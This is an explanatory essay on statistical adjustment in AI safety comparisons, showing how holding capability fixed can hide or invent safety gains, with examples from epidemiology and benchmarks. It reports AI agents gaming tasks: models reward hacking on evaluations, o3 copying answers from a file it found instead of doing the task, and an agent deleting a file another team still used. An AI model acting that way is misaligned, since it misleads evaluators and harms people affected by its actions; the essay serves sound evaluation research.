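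Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, use small causal diagrams to show whether adding a given variable to a regression moves the estimate closer to the treatment's total effect. They call a variable that moves the estimate further away a "bad control". Their Model 11 is the case with $b = 0$, in which the treatment affects the outcome only through the mediator. They write that controlling for the mediator "will block the very effect we want to estimate", and that the conclusion is the same if the treatment also has a direct effect. They assume linear relationships only to get exact formulas. With nonlinear relationships, the size of the error would change, but holding the mediator fixed would still block the path through it.

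Statisticians have warned about this since at least 1984, according to Cinelli and colleagues, when Paul Rosenbaum published a paper on adjusting for a variable "that has been affected by the treatment". The warnings haven't had much effect on practice. For *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (2021), Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres read 75 experimental articles published in three leading political science journals between 2012 and 2014. In 35 of them, the researchers had controlled for a variable that the treatment could have changed, or had dropped participants on the basis of one. In nine, the article's own analysis showed that the treatment had changed the variable.

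In these experiments, the treatment and its timing were known. The mistake is much easier to make when comparing AI models, because the "treatment" may be as loosely defined as belonging to a newer generation.

### Why a residual score subtracts even more

The average residual scores of the treated and untreated models differ by 1.6 points, compared with 2 points in the regression.

The discrepancy comes from the slope of the fitted line. Suppose that capability has a variance of 1 within each group. Half the models are treated, so $T$ has a variance of 0.25, and the variance of capability across all the models is

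$$\operatorname{Var}(C) = a^2 \operatorname{Var}(T) + \operatorname{Var}(u) = 0.25 + 1 = 1.25$$

The slope of a fitted line is the covariance of the two variables divided by the variance of the predictor. Safety and capability vary together for two reasons. Capability adds to safety, which contributes $c\operatorname{Var}(C)$ to the covariance. The treated models are also more capable and have the direct effect as well, which contributes $ab\operatorname{Var}(T)$. Dividing by the variance of capability gives a slope $m$ of

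$$m = c + \frac{ab\operatorname{Var}(T)}{\operatorname{Var}(C)} = 3 + \frac{0.5}{1.25} = 3.4$$

One more unit of capability adds only 3 points. The other 0.4 points in the line's slope come from the method's direct effect. They are counted as an effect of capability because the line was fitted without the method as a variable.

Treated models are $a$ units more capable on average, so the line predicts that they will score $am$ points higher. Subtracting that from the total effect leaves

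$$b + ac - am = b - \frac{a^2 b\operatorname{Var}(T)}{\operatorname{Var}(C)} = b\,(1 - R^2)$$

where $R^2 = a^2\operatorname{Var}(T)/\operatorname{Var}(C)$ is the share of the variance in capability that the treatment explains. Here it is 0.25/1.25, or 0.2, and 2 × 0.8 is 1.6. The residual score has lost all of the indirect effect and a fifth of the direct effect.

The loss grows quickly from a fifth as the treatment's effect on capability increases. If the method added 4 units of capability instead of 1, it would explain 80% of the variance in capability, and only 0.4 of the 2 direct points would be left.

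This is a serious problem for anyone who uses residual scores to look for safety progress between generations of models. Newer models tend to have had both more computing power and more safety training. A line fitted through old and new models together therefore rises partly because of the safety training, and subtracting the line removes some of the gains from that training.

Residualization can understate a method's effect even when capability has no effect on safety. If $c = 0$, the method's total effect is its 2 direct points, and the regression correctly gives 2. The residual comparison again gives 1.6, because the treated models are both safer and more capable, which still gives the fitted line a slope of 0.4.

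The two methods agree if the analyst also removes the part of the treatment that capability predicts. *Adjustment with Three Continuous Variables* (Knaeble, 2023) proves that residualizing the treatment alone, or both the treatment and the outcome, gives the same estimate as a regression that includes the third variable. Residualizing only the outcome gives a different estimate.

In the running example, the residual safety score has a covariance of 0.4 with the treatment. Dividing this by the treatment's full variance of 0.25 gives 1.6, while dividing it by 0.2, the variance left in the treatment after removing what capability predicts, gives 2. The analyst would also get 2 by using a line with the correct slope of 3, which would subtract only the 3 indirect points.

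Nutrition researchers use the harmless version. To estimate the effect of sugar on blood glucose, they may regress sugar intake on total energy intake and use the residual as the exposure. *Adjustment for energy intake in nutritional research* calls this "mathematically identical to the standard model". Ecologists have used the other version, comparing groups on their residuals. According to *On the misuse of residuals in ecology* (2001), 8% of the 1999 papers in the *Journal of Animal Ecology* did this, as did 2% of those in *Ecology*.

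Knaeble also simulated 33 different causal arrangements, with 1,000 datasets of 30 observations for each. One arrangement, like the running example, has a direct path and a path through a mediator. Every arrow in it has a strength of about 0.58, so the total effect is about 0.91. By the formulas above, a regression that includes the mediator should give about 0.58 on average, and residualizing the outcome should give about 0.38. Knaeble concludes, in line with standard theory, that the third variable should be left out when the treatment affects it.

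Residualizing the outcome does have some advantages in the simulations. The estimates vary relatively little from one small sample to the next, and when the third variable is a confounder, the error stays within about 0.3 even if the analyst has the direction of causation between treatment and outcome backwards. The steadier estimates are useful to analysts of AI models, who often have only a few dozen models to work with. The protection against reverse causation is less useful, because a model's score on a safety test can't have caused the training that came before it.

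### A noisy capability score

So far we have assumed that the analyst knows each model's capability exactly. In practice, capability scores come from benchmark results, which also depend on prompt wording, the choice of questions and whether any answers leaked into the training data. Suppose the measured score is true capability plus random noise. Among models that all had the method or all lacked it, the score's reliability, $r$, is the share of its variance that reflects real differences in capability.

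The noise affects one part of the calculation and leaves the other alone. Within each group, it flattens the relationship between the capability score and safety, so the slope falls from $c$ to $rc$. But the noise averages out across many models, so the treated group still scores $a$ units higher. The regression therefore subtracts $rac$ where it would have subtracted $ac$, and the coefficient on the treatment becomes

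$$b + ac - rac = b + ac\,(1 - r)$$

With a reliability of 0.8, this is 2 + 3 × 0.2, or 2.6 points. That falls between the direct effect of 2 and the total effect of 5, and I know of no practical use for it.

A less reliable test of capability gives a larger adjusted gain. At a reliability of 0.5, the same regression on the same models gives a gain of 3.5 points. Two analysts could therefore disagree about a safety method only because one used fewer benchmarks to measure capability, and a developer could report a larger gain by adjusting for a less reliable capability score.

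Residualization combines this error with the earlier one. The noise lowers the share of variance that the treatment explains from a fifth to a sixth, so the residual comparison gives five sixths of 2.6, or about 2.2 points. This is close to the direct effect only because the two errors go in opposite directions and nearly cancel.

This is also overadjustment bias. In *Overadjustment Bias and Unnecessary Adjustment in Epidemiologic Studies*, Schisterman, Cole and Platt (2009) call a variable that the mediator affects a "descending proxy" for the mediator. A benchmark score is a descending proxy for the ability that produces it.

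Schisterman and colleagues derive a formula for a treatment that works only through the mediator. If the mediator affects the proxy with strength $\beta$, and the random variation in each has a variance of 1, adjusting for the proxy divides the estimated effect by $1 + \beta^2$. A strength of 2 leaves a fifth of the effect, which matches a reliability of 0.8. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* covers the proxy case as Model 12, and its formula also leaves a fifth of the indirect effect with the invented numbers. Schisterman and colleagues stress that a larger sample doesn't remove the bias. Testing more models would make the estimate of 2.6 more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 5.

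Holding a benchmark score fixed can remove part of a method's effect on safety, even though the score only records the model's ability and changing it would not change how the model behaves. *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation of Partial Regression* (Shimokawa, 2025) gives a formula for the error in cases like this. The regression's coefficient on the score is 2.4 safety points per unit, and the method raises the score by 1 unit. The estimate of the method's effect is therefore too low by 2.4 × 1 points, which makes it 2.6 instead of 5.

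Schisterman and colleagues illustrate overadjustment with about 10 million US births from 1999 to 2001. Babies whose mothers reported smoking before pregnancy were 2.49 times as likely to die in their first 28 days as other babies. When the researchers compared babies of similar birth weight, the ratio fell to 2.03, and the difference in risk fell from 274 to 228 deaths per 100,000 births.

In the causal diagram, smoking harms the baby's development in the womb, which in turn affects birth weight. Development was not measured, so birth weight serves as a proxy for it. Adjusting for birth weight then hides some of the deaths that smoking causes, although unmeasured conditions that affect both birth weight and survival may also have contributed to the change in smoking's estimated effect.

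The fall in the ratio does not prove that the diagram is right. Some analysts treat a variable as a confounder if adjusting for it changes the estimate, and by that rule they would have kept the adjustment for birth weight. Similarly, a drop in a safety gain from 5 points to 2 after adjustment does not show whether capability is a mediator or a confounder.

### When a safety method costs capability

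Adjustment can also make a method look better than it is. Suppose a method trains a model to refuse dangerous requests but makes it worse at nearly everything else, so that it gets more facts wrong and misreads more instructions. The direct effect is still 2 points, but now $a = -1$ and the lost capability lowers the score by 3 points. The total effect is −1, so the method makes the model less safe, yet the regression still gives +2.

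The table shows what happens as the effect on capability varies, with $b = 2$ and $c = 3$ throughout and a perfectly measured capability score:

| Change in capability | Total effect on safety | Regression estimate | Residual comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 14 | 2 | 0.4 |

The regression estimate is the same in every row, so it cannot help anyone choose between a method that makes models safer overall and one that makes them less safe. The residual comparison is highest for a method that leaves capability unchanged, and it falls as capability changes more in either direction. As a result, a method that makes the model more capable and much safer can score below one that makes it less capable and slightly less safe.

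Similarly, the image classifiers trained to resist adversarial perturbations had positive effective robustness on video frames but got more of the frames wrong. If developers competed on adjusted scores, they would have little reason to care about this kind of damage, because a loss of safety that came through lower capability would not lower their scores. Publishing the capability results alongside the adjusted score would show that the model had become less capable, but readers would still need to know how much capability matters for safety to tell whether the method did more harm than good.

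### What an analyst can safely hold fixed

The regression's error is the missing $ac$, so there is no error if either $a$ or $c$ is zero. If a safety method doesn't change capability, holding capability fixed gives the total effect, usually more precisely. For example, if $e$ has a variance of 1, differences in capability account for nine tenths of the variance in safety within each group, and removing them gives the same precision with about a tenth as many models. If the method changes capability only slightly, the error is small. With $a = 0.1$, the regression gives 2 when the total effect is 2.3.

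Analysts often follow a simpler rule and adjust only for variables whose values were settled before the treatment. Cinelli and colleagues argue that this timing is neither necessary nor sufficient for a variable to be a good control. In *Negative Control Outcome Adjustment in Early-Phase Randomized Trials*, Ashby, Zhang and colleagues (2024) study small trials of HIV vaccines for infants. They adjust for measurements taken after the infants were assigned to vaccine or placebo, such as the response to a routine childhood vaccine. That response reflects how well an infant's immune system works, but the HIV vaccine should not change it.

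Ashby and colleagues call it a strong assumption that the treatment has no effect on the adjusted variable in any participant. The assumption would also be strong for capability, because further training of almost any kind could shift benchmark results a little. Analysts can check for such a shift by comparing the capability scores of treated and untreated models before they adjust.

Controlling for a cause of capability, such as model size, can be better than controlling for capability itself. If developers apply a safety method to existing base models, the method can't change the models' size or how much computing power went into them. Holding size fixed therefore preserves the whole 5-point effect while removing some of the variation between models that is unrelated to the method. Schisterman and colleagues call such a variable an "ascending proxy" and show that in a linear model, adjusting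 for one causes no bias, however strongly it affects the mediator. In the crash course, it is Model 13, a "neutral" control that may improve precision.

Size loses this advantage when the treatment is a new generation of models, because the increase in size is then part of the treatment. Holding size fixed would remove any safety gain that came from a larger model's extra capability, just as holding the capability score fixed would.

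The capability score may also depend on the safety behaviour. A model that has learned to refuse more requests might refuse some of the chemistry questions in a capability benchmark and get them marked wrong. In simulations of 100 to 100,000 observations, Schisterman and colleagues found that adjusting for a consequence of the outcome biased the estimated effect, while adjusting for a consequence of the treatment that had no effect on the outcome did not. An analyst can check for this by counting refusals separately from wrong answers on the capability benchmarks.

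## When capability is a confounder and when it is a mediator

In the 5-point example so far, a coin toss decided which models got the new training method. In practice, developers choose which models get it, and they may well try a safety method on their strongest models first. Capability then influences which models get the method, and the method also influences how capable those models become.

Under a common rule, an analyst who wants the total effect may adjust for capability as it was before the treatment, but not for capability that the treatment has changed. The rule works well in most comparisons between AI models, provided the analyst is clear about what the treatment is and when it began.

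### A safety method on base models of different strength

Suppose developers mostly apply a method to base models that are already strong. The arrows are:

base capability → use of the method

base capability → finished capability → safety

use of the method → finished capability → safety

use of the method → safety

As before, the method adds 2 safety points directly and one unit of capability, and each unit of capability adds 3 safety points. But the treated models now also start one unit of capability ahead of the untreated models. They finish two units ahead, so their average safety score is 8 points higher (2 + 3 × 2).

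| Capability held fixed | Estimated effect | What the estimate includes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 2 direct, 3 indirect, 3 from the head start |
| The base model's, before the method | 5 | 2 direct, 3 indirect |
| The finished model's, after the method | 2 | 2 direct |

The right answer is 5. With no adjustment, the method gets credit for having started with better models. Adjusting for the finished model's capability removes that advantage, but it also removes the gain that the method produced by making models more capable. The same benchmarks therefore measure a confounder when run on the base models and a mediator when run on the finished ones.

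Noise in the capability score also biases the estimate differently here. If the base models' scores have a reliability of 0.8, adjusting for them removes only four fifths of the head start, and the estimate is 5.6. More benchmarks would bring it closer to 5, whereas a more reliable score for the finished models would bring it closer to 2.

Scores for the base models are hard to get because companies that sell access only to finished models rarely publish them. Training compute might serve as a substitute. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a forum post about the *Safetywashing* results, reports a 96% correlation between compute and the capability score among base models. That figure comes from models from 2024 and earlier, and developers have since changed how they train models.

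The rule about timing can fail even when the analyst has the right scores. Suppose rich developers are more likely to use the method and also build stronger base models, while clean training data makes base models stronger and, separately, safer:

use of the method ← wealth → base capability ← clean data → safety

Base capability is a collider here because money and data quality both affect it. Among equally strong base models, those from rich developers tend to have had worse data, because money made up for the weaker data. If base capability had no other role, adjusting for it would make the method look worse than it is, even though it came before the method. In practice, base capability probably affects safety too, so ignoring it would also be wrong, and the analyst would need to measure wealth or data quality as well.

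Treatment can also start before the base model is trained, because some safety methods filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data. The treatment then affects the base model's capability, so the table's middle row no longer gives the total effect.

### A change to post-training

Post-training is everything a developer does to a model after pretraining. Suppose a change to it makes the model both better at reasoning and safer:

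new post-training → reasoning → safety

new post-training → safety

If the old and new versions start from the same base model, they have the same base capability, so there is nothing to adjust for. The finished model's reasoning score is a mediator, and holding it fixed would hide any reduction in harm that came from teaching the model to reason better.

Adjusting for capability can also hide a harmful effect. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models for reward hacking, in which an agent scores well by exploiting a flaw in how the task is checked instead of doing the task. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, two of the models tested, share an architecture and pretraining, but V3's post-training relied mainly on imitating example answers, while R1-Zero's relied on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for attempts that score well. V3 cheated in 0.6% of cases and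 R1-Zero in 13.9%.

If reinforcement learning made R1-Zero more capable, and the extra capability helped it find shortcuts, the resulting cheating is part of reinforcement learning's effect. Capability would be a rival explanation only if R1-Zero had been more capable before post-training began, and the shared pretraining rules that out. Thaman presents it as an open question in the field whether reinforcement learning raises reward hacking or is "merely correlated with other shifts such as capabilities", but for someone deciding how to train a model, the two possibilities partly overlap.

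Thaman acknowledges that the comparison is limited because the two models went through entirely different post-training pipelines. The 13.3-point gap therefore estimates the effect of choosing one pipeline over the other, and reinforcement learning may account for only some of it.

### More pretraining compute

The main reason to spend more compute on pretraining is to get a more capable model:

compute → capability → safety

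An analyst who wants to know how extra compute affects safety shouldn't hold any measure of capability fixed. The post-training recipe is a better control, because richer developers tend to spend more on both compute and safety work. The cleanest data would come from one family of models that a developer trained at several sizes and post-trained in the same way.

Adjusting for capability also leaves little variation in compute. If 96% is an ordinary linear correlation, capability accounts for about 92% of the variance in compute. Estimating compute's effect on safety from the remaining 8% makes the standard error about three and a half times as large. That 8% comes from models that used unusually high or low amounts of compute to reach their level of capability. Comparing them might show whether inefficient training affects safety, but that is of little use to someone planning a larger model.

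Sometimes capability is itself the treatment, as when researchers ask whether smarter models behave more safely. Adjusting for capability then leaves no effect to estimate, because the residuals from a fitted line always have zero correlation with the variable used to fit it. If each unit of capability adds 3 safety points and nothing else differs between the models, the line has a slope of 3 and every model has a residual of zero. The residuals would also be zero if each unit added 30 points, so they aren't evidence that capability doesn't improve safety.

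### One developer against another

A developer decides nearly everything about a model, including its capability:

developer → base capability → finished capability → safety

developer → post-training → finished capability → safety

developer → post-training → safety

If the treatment is the choice of developer, both capability measurements are mediators. A customer who wants to know how much safer one company's model is than another's should compare the safety scores without adjusting for capability.

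Often people are asking a narrower question, such as which company's safety training works better. Safety training begins after pretraining, so the base model's capability is a confounder. A company with a stronger base model may get a higher safety score even if its safety training is mediocre, so the analyst should compare what each company achieved from equally strong base models. The finished model's capability is still a mediator, because post-training can make a model safer by helping it understand requests. Controlling for that capability would penalise a company whose post-training works this way.

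Public comparisons generally hold the finished model's capability fixed because that is the score available. Wang and colleagues' audit made this kind of adjustment and found sizeable differences between developers. Its results are useful for choosing among equally capable models, but they don't isolate what each developer's safety training achieved.

### Older releases against newer ones

A release date doesn't make a model safe. It stands for everything developers changed in the meantime:

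release date → capability → safety

release date → safety work → safety

An analyst who wants to find out whether newer models are safer should not control for capability or safety work. Comparing equally capable models from different years is odd anyway, because the older one was often its developer's flagship and the newer one a small, cheap model.

The diagram changes if the treatment is capability. Release date is then a common cause of capability and safety work, so capability can appear to improve safety when the safety work caused the improvement. A commenter called shash42 raised this objection under *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* in August 2024, arguing that more capable models tend to come out later, when developers have more safety research to draw on, so the correlations in *Safetywashing* may reflect the history of AI development more than the benchmarks.

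shash42 added two consequences. If developers began removing hazardous knowledge from their newest models, the negative correlation on the WMDP test would turn positive. And researchers who wanted a benchmark to look independent of capability could lower the correlation by picking more models that had received safety interventions.

adamk, the post's first-named author, agreed that the correlations do not establish a causal connection. They depend on the capability benchmarks and on the set of models, adamk wrote, and may not hold for more capable models or new safety techniques. adamk still considered them a practical starting point for predicting which safety problems will persist as models grow. An earlier draft had put more weight on the "model class", meaning the mix of techniques that went into a model. adamk thought the method made most sense within one class, or even within one family.

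The base models in *Safetywashing* offer a partial test of shash42's explanation. They had received no safety post-training, so if that training produced the correlations, the correlations should mostly disappear among base models, but they didn't. On the conversation test MT-Bench, Ren and colleagues found a correlation with capability of 64.2% for base models, compared with 78.7% for chat models. adamk wrote that the differences between the two classes were smaller and less consistent than the team had expected. Safety training therefore probably doesn't explain most of the correlation on tests like this one. The base models provide much weaker evidence about refusing dangerous requests, which models learn to do largely in post-training.

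Comparing models within one family removes more of the confounding, because the developer and much of the data stay the same. But it leaves very few models to compare. With three sizes, the safety ranking will match the capability ranking by chance one time in six. Restricting the comparison to one family helps to isolate the effect of capability, but it is the wrong choice for measuring how much safer models have become, because new safety techniques are part of that improvement.

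adamk also hoped that researchers would find training recipes that "entangle all safety properties with capabilities", so that models became safer in every respect as they became more capable. If every developer adopted such a recipe, each generation would be safer than the last, and the residual scores would show no trend with capability at all.

Research on cheating by AI agents shows how much the choice of models matters. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes conflicting results on whether more capable models cheat more often. One study found that they generally do, except for OpenAI's GPT models. Another found that they generally do, except for Anthropic's Claude models. A third found that more capable models cheat less. If developers' training affects cheating and each study pools models from several developers,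 we would expect some developers' models to be exceptions.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its own cybersecurity tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports no clear trend with capability and attributes the differences between models largely to training techniques, including alignment training. Three successive OpenAI releases, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, cheated in 14.1%, 11.4% and 12.6% of runs, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. With 475 runs per model, the largest difference is 2.7 points with a standard error of about 2.2, so the three may well be equally prone to cheating. AISI's explanation is plausible, but opposing effects that cancel out could also produce a flat trend.

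### Two Gemini models

Newer figures contain a much larger gap. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes the scenarios as covering 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Five of the 20 models show the range:

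| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The order at the top is uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 also has a rate of 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon may not really differ. But chance can't explain the 54.8-point gap between Google's two models, 3.8 Flash and Neon. Google announced 3.8 Flash on 2 September, and Gray Swan dates its report on Neon 18 November, eleven weeks later.

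Neon may cheat less because it is more capable. In Thaman's tests, models that almost never cheated on standard tasks did so more often on harder versions, perhaps because they couldn't find an honest solution. If so, a weaker model would start cheating on easier tasks. But 3.8 Flash was not a weak model. *Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash is built for agents* (Plumb, 2026) reports Google's statement that 3.8 Flash beat many larger models on the coding benchmark DeepSWE.

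Differences in training are the other obvious explanation. *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* (Doshi and Popa, 2026) presents the model as suited to agentic workflows. If Google prepared it for that work by rewarding it on automatically scored tasks, it may have learned to exploit the scoring, as R1-Zero perhaps did. Google may also have trained the Gemini 4 models specifically not to cheat. It is less likely that Google neglects safety in general, since Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the best at resisting instructions that attackers hide in the material an agent reads.

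The results for the other Gemini 4 models are weak evidence that training explains the difference. Their cheating rates run from 8.0% to 19.5%, so even the highest is far below 3.8 Flash's. If these models share a training recipe and differ mainly in capability, capability changes the rate by about 11 points within that generation, and something else must account for most of the 55-point difference. But 3.8 Flash might be weaker than all of them at these tasks, and cheating could rise steeply once a model can't find an honest solution.

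A capability-adjusted score wouldn't show whether Neon's extra capability or Google's training had reduced the cheating, because it would be the same in either case. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in safety evaluation, warns that cheating rates from different models do not separate the effect of scale from those of training, prompting, architecture or the mix of tasks.

A better test would be to remove the shortcut and see whether 3.8 Flash can do the task honestly. In one run Thaman describes, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain entries in a large log file. An honest solution took about eight steps, but o3 found a file containing the answers and copied them in two steps. When Thaman removed that file, o3 solved the task honestly. If 3.8 Flash also succeeded without its shortcuts, lack of ability would not explain why it used them.

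Transcripts could help with scenarios where the problem is a harmful side effect. Faisal describes an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. The transcript could show whether the agent never realised the file was in use, which is a mistake a more capable agent might avoid, or saw the warning signs and deleted the file anyway, which extra capability may not fix.

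The most informative experiment, which only Google could run, would apply each model's post-training to the other's base model and test all four combinations. If 3.8 Flash's post-training produced the high cheating rate on either base model, post-training would be the main cause. If 3.8 Flash's base model had the high rate with either post-training, the cause would lie in pretraining, and capability would be a strong candidate.

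## Misreading adjusted results: the Table 2 fallacy and Lord's paradox

An analyst can choose the right variables to hold fixed and still misread the results. Medical researchers often read every coefficient in a regression as the same kind of effect, a mistake that epidemiologists call the Table 2 fallacy. In Lord's paradox, which comes from educational testing, two analysts compare groups that started at different levels. One compares the groups' gains, the other adjusts for where they started, and the two reach opposite conclusions from the same scores. Both problems can arise when researchers compare safety at equal capability.

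### One table, two kinds of effect

In a typical epidemiology article, the first table describes the participants and the second gives the results of a regression. The second table has a row for the exposure under study and often one for each variable the researchers adjusted for. Westreich and Greenland (2013) warn in *The Table 2 Fallacy* that readers tend to interpret all the rows the same way, although the rows usually mean different things.

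Their example is a study of whether HIV infection raises a person's risk of having a stroke in the next ten years. They assume these arrows:

age → smoking → HIV → stroke

age → HIV

age → stroke

smoking → stroke

Age and smoking are confounders here, so researchers have to adjust for both to estimate the effect of HIV on stroke. If the diagram is right, the HIV row of the table then shows a total effect. But the regression also holds HIV fixed when it estimates the effect of smoking, and HIV is a mediator between smoking and stroke. The smoking row therefore leaves out any strokes that smoking causes by making HIV infection more likely. The age row leaves out any effect that age has through smoking or HIV.

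An unmeasured variable can bias some rows of the table without affecting others. Suppose such a variable affects both smoking and stroke. The HIV row is still correct, because the unmeasured variable is connected to HIV only through smoking, which the regression holds fixed. The smoking row now mixes the effect of smoking with the effect of the unmeasured variable. The age row is also wrong, because age and the unmeasured variable both affect smoking, which makes smoking a collider. Dropping smoking from the regression wouldn't solve the problem, because the researchers need it for the HIV row.

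*The Table 2 Fallacy*, a tutorial on the causal diagram website DAGitty, gives the rule of thumb that readers can usually interpret at most one coefficient in a regression as a total effect.

Bandoli, Palmsten, Chambers and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Table 2 fallacy*, measured how much this matters in data on 2,963,888 births in California between 2007 and 2012. They estimated how preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy, affects the risk of preterm birth. Their first regression adjusted for earlier preterm births, alcohol abuse, the mother's education and other social factors. They then fitted a separate regression for each of three adjustment variables to estimate that variable's total effect.

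| Variable | What its row in the first regression showed | Change in its own regression |
|---|---|---|
| Previous preterm birth | A direct effect | 10% higher |
| Alcohol abuse | An effect mixed with that of drug abuse | 23% lower |
| Mother's education | Roughly the total effect | Almost none |

The 10% error from reading a direct effect as a total one is modest, and the larger error for alcohol came from an ordinary confounder. But the error from misreading a direct effect depends on how much of the total effect passes through the other variables in the regression. In the invented safety example, that error is 3 points out of 5.

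### Reading the capability row

The regression in that example includes the new training method and the capability score, so a table of its results would have these two rows:

| Variable | Coefficient | Kind of effect |
|---|---|---|
| New training method | 2 | Direct |
| Capability, per unit | 3 | Total |

The training method's total effect is 5 points, but its row shows only the part that doesn't pass through capability. The capability row shows a total effect, because the regression holds fixed the method, which is a common cause of capability and safety, and includes nothing that lies between the two. Since the rows show different kinds of effect, comparing them could easily mislead someone into concluding that capability matters more for safety than the training method does.

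In the HIV study, the coefficient for the exposure of interest estimated its total effect, while the coefficients for the adjustment variables estimated only part of theirs. A regression that adjusts for finished capability reverses this, so the treatment's coefficient estimates only part of its effect. That makes the fallacy more harmful here than in most medical tables.

The two coefficients also have different units. The 2 is the difference between models that had the method and models that didn't, while the 3 is the effect of one unit on an arbitrary capability scale. If the analyst multiplied every capability score by ten, the 3 would become 0.3 and the method would seem to matter more than capability, even though the models hadn't changed.

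Separate regressions solve the first problem. The regression without capability estimates the method's total effect at 5 points, and the regression with both variables estimates the effect of capability at 3 points per unit. The analyst shouldn't add these to get 8, because the method raises capability by one unit and its 5 points already include the resulting 3.

A regression that adjusts for the right variable can still have a misleading row in its results table. When developers mostly apply the method to strong base models, adjusting for the base model's capability correctly estimates the method's effect at 5 points. The row for base capability shows 3 points per unit, but this is only the direct effect, which leaves out the points a stronger base model gains by being more likely to get the method. Suppose half the models get the method, the treated models start one unit ahead on average,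 and base capability has a variance of 1 within each group. Each extra unit of base capability then goes with a 20-percentage-point higher chance of getting the method, which adds another point on average (0.2 × 5), so a regression on base capability alone gives 4 points per unit.

### Language ability and safety in ten countries

Real benchmark data raise the same difficulty in a less obvious form. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim et al., 2026) tested ten frontier models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in ten languages, each paired with one country. One part of the benchmark measures how often models give in to disguised requests for help with locally specific harms, such as a fraud that exploits South Korea's system of large housing deposits. The other part measures how often models notice a cultural mistake hidden in an ordinary request, such as a plan to throw away bread in Turkey,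 where people consider this disrespectful.

Choi and colleagues wanted to know whether general language ability explained the results. They gave every model the same 500 questions from Global-MMLU, a multilingual version of the academic test MMLU, in all ten languages. This produced 100 pairs of a model and a language, and they calculated the correlations twice:

| MMLU accuracy and... | All 100 pairs | After removing model and language means |
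|---|---|---|
| Attack success (lower is safer) | −0.47 | −0.03 |
| Cultural sensitivity (higher is better) | +0.84 | +0.23 |

To remove the means, an analyst subtracts from each score the model's average over the ten languages and the language's average over the ten models. The remaining correlation measures only whether a model that is unusually good at a language, such as Korean, also tends to be unusually safe in it. "Unusually" here means compared both with the model's own results in other languages and with other models' results in the same language.

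Ability could affect safety by much broader paths:

language → ability → safety

model → ability → safety

If models miss harmful requests in Hindi because they understand it less well than English, most of that effect appears in the Hindi average, which the subtraction removes. Subtracting each model's own average also removes the advantage of a model that is safer in every language because it understands every language better. Only the ability specific to one model in one language is left, and there is little of it. The languages' average accuracies range only from 84.4% for Korean to 89.2% for English. A single score on 500 questions has a standard error of about 1.6 points, although some of that error cancels because every score used the same questions. With so little real variation left, the correlation with attack success could fall close to zero even if ability mattered a great deal.

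Removing the means is still useful because it also removes confounders. Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3 failed to resist more than 90% of the attacks and detected fewer than 15% of the cultural mistakes. Their developers may have done less safety training, which has nothing to do with language ability. Some countries' attacks may also be harder to resist than others'. So the correlations in the left-hand column include confounding, and those in the right-hand column leave out most of the effect being studied.

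The published averages allow a rough check of whether language affects safety scores through ability. Across the ten languages, average MMLU accuracy correlates at −0.43 with average attack success and +0.59 with average cultural sensitivity. Without English, these correlations shrink to −0.05 and +0.10. Models may be safer in English because they understand it best, or because developers do most of their safety training in it. Ten languages are too few to settle the question, and the evidence that the path through ability is important is weak.

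Choi and colleagues conclude only that general language ability alone does not explain the safety differences, and their data support this. They fitted a regression with MMLU accuracy and a separate intercept for each model, then added an intercept for each language. The share of variance explained rose by 3.4 percentage points for attack success and 9.1 for cultural sensitivity, far more than expected by chance. Average MMLU accuracy was almost the same in Korean and Turkish, but attacks succeeded 52.8% of the time in Korean and 39.1% in Turkish.

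That regression doesn't show that language matters more than ability. Its language coefficients leave out any effect a language has through measured ability, so comparing them with the MMLU coefficient would be the Table 2 fallacy again. The results also don't rule out that improving a model's Hindi would make it safer in Hindi. Choi and colleagues add that they can't separate the effect of a language from that of its country, since each language represents only one country.

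Low ability can also reduce the attack success rate, making a weak model look safe. Choi and colleagues tested 27 models built for particular countries, and some of the weakest appeared to resist attacks well. Attacks on the French model CroissantLLM succeeded only 8.0% of the time, but 62.9% of its answers were irrelevant or incoherent, and only 29.1% were proper refusals. Choi and colleagues counted the irrelevant answers separately, which corrects the safety score itself in a way that no adjustment for capability could.

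### Two right answers about the same update

Frederic Lord described his paradox in 1967, and Pearl (2016), in *Lord's Paradox Revisited*, reprints the story in full. A university wants to know how its dining hall food affects students' weight and whether the effect differs by sex, so it weighs every student in September and again in June. Many individuals gain or lose weight, but the distribution of weights within each sex is the same in June as in September. One statistician concludes that nothing of interest has happened to either group. Another compares men and women who had the same weight in September and finds that the men gained substantially more.

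Lord thought both conclusions were "visibly correct," and he inferred that no logical or statistical procedure could reliably adjust for preexisting differences between groups.

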